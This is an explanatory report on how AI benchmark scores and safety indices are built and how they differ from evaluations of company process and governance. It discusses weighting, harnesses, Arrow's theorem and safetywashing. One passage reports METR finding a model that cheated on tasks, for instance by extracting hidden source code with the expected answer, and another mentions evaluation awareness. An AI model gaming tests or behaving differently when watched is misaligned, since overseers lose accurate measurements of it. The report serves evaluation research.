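# Benchmark scores and the evaluation of process and governance in AI safety

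## What is the difference between scoring a model and evaluating the organisation behind it?

AI evaluation can mean testing a model or something closer to inspecting the company that built it. To test a model, an evaluator gives it a set of tasks, marks the answers and reports a score for comparison with rival models. To evaluate a company, an evaluator examines how it searches for dangers, who decides on a release and what happens when something goes wrong, then reports a judgement. Readers easily mistake one kind of result for the other because both activities are called evaluation and both end in league tables.

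In July 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, received both a score for a model and a grade for its safety practices. On 17 July its Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, which measures model capability, with 60 points against 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published the same month, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade the safety practices of nine AI companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

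The two results do not contradict each other, because the 60 describes how well a model performs on tests and the C+ describes how a company behaves. The grade also does not take into account the launch of the top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and Anthropic launched the model on 9 June.

### From a question to a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI models. Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known example, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in many academic fields. One question, which Riemer and Peter (2026) describe for general readers, is how many paired tendons a particular sesamoid bone (a small bone embedded in a tendon) supports in hummingbirds.

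The evaluator sends this question to the model with a standard instruction to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Suppose the model replies with a number and states 80% confidence. A second language model then marks the reply against the answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper behind the benchmark, used OpenAI's o3-mini for this. The method works because the answers are short and precise, and the marker only has to allow for equivalent ways of writing them. The mark is 1 or 0, and a model that admits it does not know gets 0, as it would for a wrong guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that most evaluations use this all-or-nothing marking as their main measure.

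Then comes the averaging. With *k* questions, and *p* standing for the mark on each, the score is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* calls this "pass@1" because only the first attempt at each question counts. The firm runs the exam's 2,158 text-only questions, so a single question like the hummingbird one changes a model's accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points.

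A *metric* is the rule that turns marks into a number, and one benchmark can have several. Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is 50% on a batch of questions and it gets half of them right, it is well calibrated on that batch. The same model would be badly calibrated if its stated confidence were 80% and it got only a fifth right, regardless of how it ranked on accuracy.

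A *composite index* combines several benchmarks or indicators into one number for each model or company. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index in June, it gave Humanity's Last Exam, one of ten components, a weight of 12%. At that weight, one text question is worth about 0.006 of an index point, so a one-point lead, such as Claude Fable 5 had over GPT-5.6 Sol, corresponds to about 180 such questions if all else is equal. The score also depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on its launch day (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 60 a week later, after the firm had replaced three tests, dropped one and changed the weights.

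A benchmark score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something the evaluator does not measure directly, in this case expert knowledge or, for the whole index, general intelligence. Evaluators of companies depend on proxies too. A written whistleblowing policy is easy to obtain and read, but the willingness of staff to speak up is hard to observe from outside. The Future of Life Institute judged the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

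### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine faced a similar problem long before AI did, in deciding how to judge whether a hospital or doctor gives good care. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, Avedis Donabedian (2005) separated three things an assessor might look at, and his division has been standard in the field since.

*Outcome* is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival. Few people dispute that outcomes matter, and Donabedian called them the "ultimate validators" of the quality of care. But much besides care affects them, some take decades to appear, and assessors cannot tell from a bad outcome alone which part of the care was at fault. *Process* is the care itself. Assessors ask whether the doctor followed what is currently known to be good practice, for example by taking a full history, ordering the right tests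 and justifying the diagnosis. These judgements are less stable than mortality figures, and someone must first specify the standards. *Structure* is the setting, including equipment, staff qualifications, administrative organisation and finance. Information on structure is fairly concrete and accessible, but the link between good structure and good care is often not well established.

The division carries over to AI developers reasonably well, though one item takes some thought.

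| Item | Place in the division | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A board's power to stop a release | Structure | The power exists whether or not the board ever uses it |
| A release procedure | Process | Staff carry it out, and an assessor can check whether they did |
| A benchmark score | Process, as an intermediate result | It comes out of a step on the way to use |
| A count of incidents | Outcome | It records events in the world |

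A benchmark score measures a model's performance on test tasks, though it can look like an outcome because it arrives at the end of training and a higher number seems to mean that the work went well. It fits Donabedian's category of process. He described care as a chain in which each step produces an intermediate end that is itself a means to something further, and he counted measurements of those intermediate ends as process. He also distinguished the care a doctor provides from the doctor's *capacity* to provide it, which researchers can assess with hypothetical test situations, as a benchmark does for a model. Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5 before its release and published the score of 64.9 on launch day, when the public had barely begun to use the model, so the score could not have recorded the model's effects on them. Evaluators also run benchmarks on models that have been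 on the market for months, but those scores still come from test tasks.

Donabedian worried that physicians might practise differently when they know a colleague is watching, and he regarded the size of that effect as an unsolved problem. AI researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may also change its behaviour.

An *outcome measure*, by contrast, records what happened in use, such as harms, failures or incidents. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of such events. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed its 300 most recent entries and found that some involved self-driving cars, which have little to do with general-purpose models, and one concerned invented citations in a machine learning textbook. Many causes contribute to a raw count of incidents, much as Donabedian said of mortality,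 so the count would be a poor measure of any one developer.

### What evaluators ask about a company

*Process evaluation* is an assessment of how work is done: how a developer looks for risks, runs tests, decides on releases and handles incidents. Much of this starts from the developer's *safety framework*, its published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Three questions show the flavour:

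- Does the company assess the risks of a new model before its own staff use it widely, or only afterwards? The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI do it before.
- If a test result crosses a danger threshold, does a procedure connect that result to the decision on deployment? The institute found no such procedure at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.
- Does the version that the testers examined match the version that customers get?

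*Governance evaluation* is an assessment of who decides, who can object or stop a release, and who answers for the result. Here an evaluator might ask:

- Which body can halt a deployment independently of the chief executive? The institute could not establish this for Google DeepMind.
- Can the leadership overrule the internal safety group? At OpenAI it can, and the institute advised the company to remove that power.
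- Does an employee with a concern have a channel for raising it, and protection from reprisal afterwards?

Process evaluation corresponds closely to Donabedian's process, and governance evaluation falls mostly under his structure, though the two are not cleanly separated. A rule that the board may stop a release is structure, but whether the board received the test results in time to use the rule is process. An evaluator who asks about one will usually end up asking about the other.

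How much an evaluator can learn depends on access. The Future of Life Institute used public material and a voluntary survey of companies. In an *audit*, an independent party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues split this into two tasks. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about the amount of computing power behind a model. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period with agreed access. The developer may also have to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

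### The model, the system and the organisation

People use "the model" to mean at least three different things. The *model* itself is the trained network. The *deployed system* is what people use, which includes the model, its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it may use, and the monitoring around it. The *organisation* is the company, including all its models and systems, whether released or not, its computing hardware, and the people and rules that govern them.

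Claude Fable 5 shows how easily the first two can be confused. It shares its underlying model with another Anthropic product, Claude Mythos 5, and adds safety guardrails for public use. The two are different systems built on one model, so a test of whether each will help with a dangerous request could well give different results. Artificial Analysis also listed Fable 5's Intelligence Index entry with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback, so the 60 is not strictly a score for a single model.

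A finding about one of these objects does not automatically hold for another. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion about a company's overall risk drawn from a sound examination of some part of it. An auditor can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss an internal research version with wider permissions. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm inside software that chains many actions together. A company may guard its public product carefully but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, where a thief could take them and run the model without the public safeguards. The error can also overstate risk, since strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the risk low.

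The Future of Life Institute's letter grades for companies are also partly judgements of their models. The experts on its panel had benchmark results as well as policies and survey answers, and the institute told the French developer Mistral to improve its weak performance on safety benchmarks.

### What a score is valid for

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it is said to measure (the "construct"), such as intelligence, honesty or safety. A perfectly repeatable score has poor construct validity if it measures something else. For example, *Humanity's Last Exam* takes low accuracy with high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that calibration error cannot measure hallucination properly, even when it is calculated correctly. A model that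 answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero, while a model that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has an error of 100% and has not hallucinated once.

Validity also depends on how the score will be used. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, separates two uses. A developer can use a benchmark to *steer*, by checking whether this week's version is better than last week's, or somebody can use it to *certify*, by judging whether a system is good enough to allow into a hospital. Educational evaluators have called these formative and summative evaluation, respectively, since Michael Scriven's work of 1967.

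Steering requires only that the results be in the right order. Koyejo's best evidence that rankings can hold when scores change is an experiment by Recht and colleagues (2019), who built a fresh test set for ImageNet, a standard benchmark for image recognition. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, yet the models kept almost exactly the same ranking. That result covers new and harder questions of the same kind, and Koyejo warns that training aimed at the test can change the ranking as well. Certifying requires the score itself to be meaningful, and the evidence for that is weaker. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, points out that we cannot tell from a score of 90% alone whether it is excellent or merely good. He adds that the tests a developer uses to improve a model cannot be used to demonstrate its abilities afterwards, since the model has in effect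 trained for them.

Mistakes also affect different people in the two uses. A developer who relies on a misleading score wastes a training run. When a misleading score is used to certify a system that was not ready, the harm usually falls on people who had no say in the measurement. A company considering buying the system can at least try it on a small scale first. A regulator often cannot, and has to set a threshold in advance that developers will then work to meet.

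The same distinction between steering and certifying applies to evaluations of organisations. The Future of Life Institute tries to steer companies with grades intended to create reputational pressure and a list of things to improve. A grade such as C+ is not a certificate, and the institute does not present it as a licence to operate. Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to a certificate, with four levels of assurance that indicate how far outsiders may rely on an audit's findings. They say the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

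## How is a single score built, and what is lost in building it?

A test of an AI model produces many separate attempts, and the maker of an index takes about six decisions to turn them into one number. The maker chooses the tasks and the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the tasks and controls what the model can see, remember and use. A scoring rule turns each attempt into a mark. Normalisation puts marks from different tests on a common scale, weighting sets how much each test counts, and aggregation combines the weighted marks. Any of these decisions can change the number, and most can change which model ranks first.

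### Choosing the tasks

Artificial Analysis changed the tasks in its Intelligence Index twice within days in September 2026. Version 4.2, released on 4 September, dropped a set of science questions called GPQA Diamond because the best models scored too near the top for the test to separate them (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led that version, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Version 4.3 then replaced two more tests, which together carried 15% of the weight, and the same two models tied at 53. On one of the new tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. That test carries 10% of the weight, so Astra's lead on it is worth 0.7 points on the index.

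Older models' scores fell much further between July and version 4.3, with Claude Fable 5 losing ten points and GPT-5.6 Sol losing twelve. They fell because the tests got harder, so models can be compared only within one version of the index. The firm has decent reasons for the changes. A saturated test is of little use, and tests with private questions or answers, which made up 45% of the weight in version 4.3, are harder for developers to game.

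### Choosing the harness

The clearest case of a harness changing a score is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

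A model plays each game over many requests, so what it retains from earlier requests matters. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7%, even with the effort set to "none".

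Both numbers have a sensible purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

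Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread after the launch was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and admits that TNW printed it too. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, while Astra's 99.9% came from the other harness. Astra's improvement on the Standard harness is still very large, but smaller than the published comparison suggested.

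### Choosing the scoring rule

Scoring rules differ in how they treat partial success. AutomationBench-AA tests whether a model can carry out office workflows across several business applications. Artificial Analysis gives the model the percentage of objectives it completed on each task, but gives it zero if it broke a guardrail, a condition it was supposed to leave intact. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under this rule. The same attempts would have scored 41.6% under a rule that gave credit only for completing every objective in a task without breaking a guardrail.

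METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, met a harder version of the problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a *time horizon*: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

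| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure penalises a model that might have managed the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for finding the answer key. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, and it relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

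The 11.3 hours and the other two figures also leave out how often Sol cheated, which matters to readers interested in safety. METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any public model it had evaluated on the same harness.

### The Artificial Analysis index: a weighted average

The Intelligence Index has a simple formula. If *s* is a model's score on a component, between 0 and 1, and *w* is that component's weight, then

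Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ), where the weights add up to 1.

Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine evaluations in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Rating from checklists and comparisons between models |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives, zero after a guardrail violation |
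| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Credit only if the answer meets every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode | 15% | Tests and a checklist, zero after failing a blocking check |
| | Terminal-Bench | 10% | Pass or fail |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Pass or fail |
| | CritPt | 10% | Right or wrong |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and avoidance of hallucination (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Right or wrong |

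Normalisation deserves more attention than it usually gets because it can act as a second weight that does not appear in the column of weights. AA-Briefcase is an example. Its result is an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, which has no natural zero or maximum. To fit the rating into the formula, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 therefore becomes 0.25. A further 100 rating points add 0.05, which at a weight of 15% raises the index by 0.75 points. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same 100 rating points would raise it by 1.5.

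Artificial Analysis accepts that different weights would suit different readers. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights capabilities separately for each profession, according to how often they come up in that profession's work. AA-Briefcase makes up 30% of the index for finance and accounting, twice its share of the general index.

An average can hide large differences between categories. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who keeps an online gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 on version 5.0 of the index. Its category scores are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. A company that wants help with office documents and a laboratory that wants help with physics would see the same total, though the model scores about three times as high in knowledge work as in science.

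### The Epoch Capabilities Index: a fitted ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its index without setting weights by hand. It has to compare models from different years, which have rarely been run on the same tests because old benchmarks become too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on one scale so that researchers can follow progress over time and detect when it speeds up.

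The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It rests on one equation, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives as

performance(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here *C_m* is the capability of model *m*, the number Epoch publishes. *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α_b* is its slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. If capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%.

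For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On WeirdML, the exponent is −0.08 × 4.6, or about −0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI, the steeper slope gives 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

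Epoch AI starts with only the scores and estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that make the observed scores plausible. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a version that used 41 benchmarks. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how far the model's capability is from the benchmark's difficulty. The fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the mean with a 90% interval.

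The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the distance between those two models. The scale has no maximum.

The main assumption, which Epoch AI states openly, is that a single number can describe each model's capability. The equation cannot represent a model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at coding, so the fit treats that unevenness as noise around one underlying ability. Epoch AI therefore warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering.

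### Averages, minimums and profiles

Suppose model X scores 90 on coding and 60 on safe refusals, a test of whether it declines harmful requests. Model Y scores 75 and 80. Which is better depends on the rule:

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% coding, 30% refusals | 81 | 76.5 | X |
| 40% coding, 60% refusals | 72 | 78 | Y |
| Lower of the two scores | 60 | 75 | Y |

The order flips when coding has a weight of four-sevenths, or about 57%. Whether the weight should be above or below that depends on how much coding ability someone is prepared to give up for safer refusals, not on the test results.

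An average hides weakness because a gain on one test can offset a loss on another. If coding has a weight of 70% and refusals 30%, three extra points on coding make up for seven lost on refusals. X's refusal score could fall from 60 to 46 and X would still come first. This is harmless if the two skills are substitutes, as two kinds of programming task might be for some customers, but better code doesn't help someone harmed because the model complied with a request it should have declined.

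Taking the minimum prevents this kind of compensation. X gets 60 however well it codes, so its developer can raise the score only by fixing the refusals. But the rule discards a lot of information. A model with 61 on both tests would beat X, despite being 29 points worse at coding and only one point better at refusals.

The minimum also depends on how hard the tests are. If the coding test were harder and both models lost 30 points on it, X would have 60 and 60, and Y would have 45 and 80. X would then rank first by the minimum, though neither model had changed. A weighted average would keep the models in the same order, because both would lose the same amount. A less drastic alternative is to require a threshold, such as a refusal score of at least 70, before a model can enter the ranking, but whoever sets the threshold has to justify it.

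In some parts of the Artificial Analysis index, good work on a task can't offset a failure in the same task. For example, a guardrail violation reduces the task's score to zero. But because scores are averaged across tasks, high scores on other tasks can still offset that zero. The AutomationBench-AA component is worth five index points, so a model that broke a guardrail on one in ten of its tasks would lose at most half a point.

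A *profile* avoids the problem by reporting the scores separately. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue for several measures that constrain one another, each covering one dimension. They object that a single score hides trade-offs between dimensions, and that people then become overconfident in the result. They concede that the demand for single scores is understandable, since regulators want definite thresholds and buyers want to compare products.

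Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark gives a small profile of this kind. It has over 1,010 prompts designed to get dangerous help from a model, each paired with a harmless counterpart. One score measures how far the model complies with the dangerous prompts, and the other measures how often it refuses the harmless ones. A model that refused everything would look perfect on the first score alone. Scale AI still ranks the models by the risk score and puts the refusal score in brackets, so a reader who skims the results will see a single ranking.

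A profile with more dimensions often has no overall winner. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating to score well, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. With a profile, the person who will use the model decides which hazard matters more, and that person probably knows more about the use than the maker of an index does.

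### What Arrow's theorem implies

A ranking over many benchmarks resembles an election, with the tests as voters and the models as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous result about such elections in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He looked for a rule that would turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent overall ranking, and he set three conditions:

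- If every voter puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank A against B, and a third candidate makes no difference.
- No single voter dictates the result.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates and at least two voters (but finitely many), no rule can satisfy all of this.

Ranking models by majority vote across tests can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a coding test ranks three models A, B, C, a mathematics test ranks them B, C, A, and a refusal test ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no model beats both of the others.

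Averaging the ranks fails differently, because adding other models can change which of two models comes out ahead. Suppose X beats Y on two tests and Y beats X on a third, so X has the better average rank. Now add two weaker models that come below both X and Y on the first two tests but between them on the third. X's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, and Y's become 2, 2 and 1. Y now has the better average, though neither model's answers have changed.

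The theorem does not imply that every ranking of models is meaningless. If one model is ahead on every test, any reasonable rule puts it first. Cycles can occur only when the tests disagree, and they may never occur when the tests rank the models in much the same order.

More importantly, Arrow's rules use only the order of the candidates, while benchmarks also report by how much one model beats another. A weighted average with fixed weights and fixed scales uses that information and meets all three conditions, but its maker has to claim that a point on one test is worth a definite number of points on another. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if the overall ranking must stay the same no matter how each voter's scale is separately stretched or shifted. The maker of a benchmark index therefore still has to judge how the tests compare, and the scores provide a way to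 express that judgement.

The condition about third candidates also matters in practice, because an Elo rating comes from comparisons within a pool of models and can shift when new models join. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model. Epoch AI's fit can also shift, because a new model's results change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, and therefore the estimated capability of models that took them earlier.

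### The case for composites

The best argument for combining tests is that each one is noisy. If nine tests each have an independent error of about three points, their simple average has an error of about one, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes this argument about mathematics benchmarks. Any one of them may contain wrong answer keys or questions that a model saw in training, but many together should give a better estimate of the model's mathematical ability.

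The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the tests' errors are independent, since an error that all the tests share does not average out. One possible source of shared error is a language model that grades several of the tests. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that graded three of its tests with a single newer one. Most models' scores changed by less than a point and the leaders stayed the same, which is reassuring, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the one-point gap between first and second place in July.

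Composites also lose little information when the skills they combine are strongly correlated. A model that is better at coding is then usually better at science too, so changing the weights rarely changes the ranking. There is good evidence that capability scores share a strong common factor, but what it represents is less clear. Kearns analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the main factor in a standard statistical model seemed to largely reflect the size of the language models. When he separated size from ability, his estimates predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate a model's size to its performance.

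This defence covers skills that improve together, but it gives much less support to an index that mixes capability with safety. Gasser and colleagues point out that a model may improve sharply on one of safety, robustness and fairness while getting worse on another. The weights then determine the ranking, as with X and Y.

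## Do benchmark scores measure safety?

A safety benchmark records how a model responds to a set of prompts, such as requests for help with a crime. Several research groups have tested whether the resulting scores measure safety. They found that most scores reflect something narrower, such as a habit of refusing one kind of request, and that some mainly reflect how capable the model is.

### What "harmless" means

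The problem begins with definitions, and it is not limited to safety benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language model benchmarks of every kind. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

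Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

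The missing uncertainty estimates matter because small differences between scores can be due to chance. Simple Safety Tests, a popular benchmark, has 100 prompts. If a model passes 94 of them, and we treat the prompts as a random sample of similar requests, the 95% margin of error is nearly five points either way. A lead of two or three points over a rival could easily be luck.

"Harmlessness" is one of the contested terms that Bean and colleagues mention. It is harder to define than working code. An evaluator can test a program that is supposed to sort a list by running it and checking the output. But suppose someone asks a model how many tablets of a common painkiller are dangerous. The question could come from a parent whose child has just swallowed some and who needs the answer at once, or from a person in despair who might use it to attempt suicide. Both could use the same words, so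 the evaluator can't mark the reply without assuming something about who asked. A refusal can also do harm. The maker of a benchmark has to decide how to score such cases, and a developer who would decide differently may get a low score for a model that behaves exactly as intended.

### What the tests ask

HELM Safety, a suite from researchers at Stanford University, combines five datasets and reports a single average. Four of them consist of harmful requests: HarmBench, Simple Safety Tests, AnthropicRedTeam and part of XSTest. The fifth, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias. A BBQ question might describe an old man and a young man and ask which of them was forgetful. The model should use any clue in the description and, if there is none, answer that nobody can tell.

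AIR-Bench 2024 is broader. Its makers drew on government regulations and company policies to write 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk.

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe how a judge, itself a language model, marks the replies to harmful requests. HarmBench has 100 prompts that try to get a model to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppose that one of these asks for the full lyrics of a recent song. The judge gives

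- 1 if the model explicitly declines,
- 0 if it prints the lyrics,
- 0.5 if it does neither, for instance because it rambles about the singer.

HELM Safety averages the marks of two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, so if one gives 1 and the other 0.5, the item gets 0.75. The HarmBench score is the average over all 400 HarmBench items, and it goes into the average for the whole suite.

In the lyrics example, a model that never learned the song cannot print it, so it will probably score at least 0.5 even if it would have complied had it known the lyrics.

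### One score, several behaviours

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used HELM Safety's published results for 81 models to test whether the four datasets of harmful requests measure a single tendency to refuse. On three of the datasets, nearly every model passed nearly every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so the scores barely distinguished the models. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to analyse.

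If a single tendency explains all the answers, one number per model should be enough to predict what each model passes, much as in Epoch AI's index. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best version with one number per model gave the hidden results a typical probability of about 72%. A version with three numbers per model, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, reached about 77% and did better in all five repetitions.

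Copyright stands out most, because a model's ability on direct requests correlates at 0.79 with its ability on requests inside a scenario but at only 0.45 with its ability on copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on what the model memorised in training, which has little to do with judging whether a request is harmful. When they removed the copyright items, using two numbers still gave slightly better predictions than using one, but they do not claim this proves there are two distinct tendencies.

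The mixture can also distort comparisons between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability differed noticeably on 13 items. When the researchers matched models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. Most of the apparent difference might have come from lumping the items together, or the finer matching might have hidden a real difference. The sample of 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models is too small to tell which.

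HarmBench still gives a rough idea of which models refuse more, since a correlation of 0.79 is high. But two models with the same total score may differ a lot in what they refuse.

### Safetywashing

A more damaging possibility is that a safety score rises whenever a model gets smarter. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, and devised a way to check which benchmarks make this easy.

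They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including ones on mathematics and medical exam questions, and put the scores on a common scale. They then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they called it the capabilities score. They correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and 0% means they are unrelated.

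| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Helpful replies in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite tricks in the prompt | −31.4% |
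| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability or to the computing power used in training. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks in the last two rows of the table, so a developer could not raise those scores just by building a stronger model.

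Calibration shows how much can depend on the formula. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. If *c* is the model's stated confidence in an answer and *a* is its actual accuracy at that confidence, then for answers that are simply right or wrong

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

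A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. The first term of the Brier score is therefore zero for both, but the second term is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other. This makes the more accurate model look better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first term.

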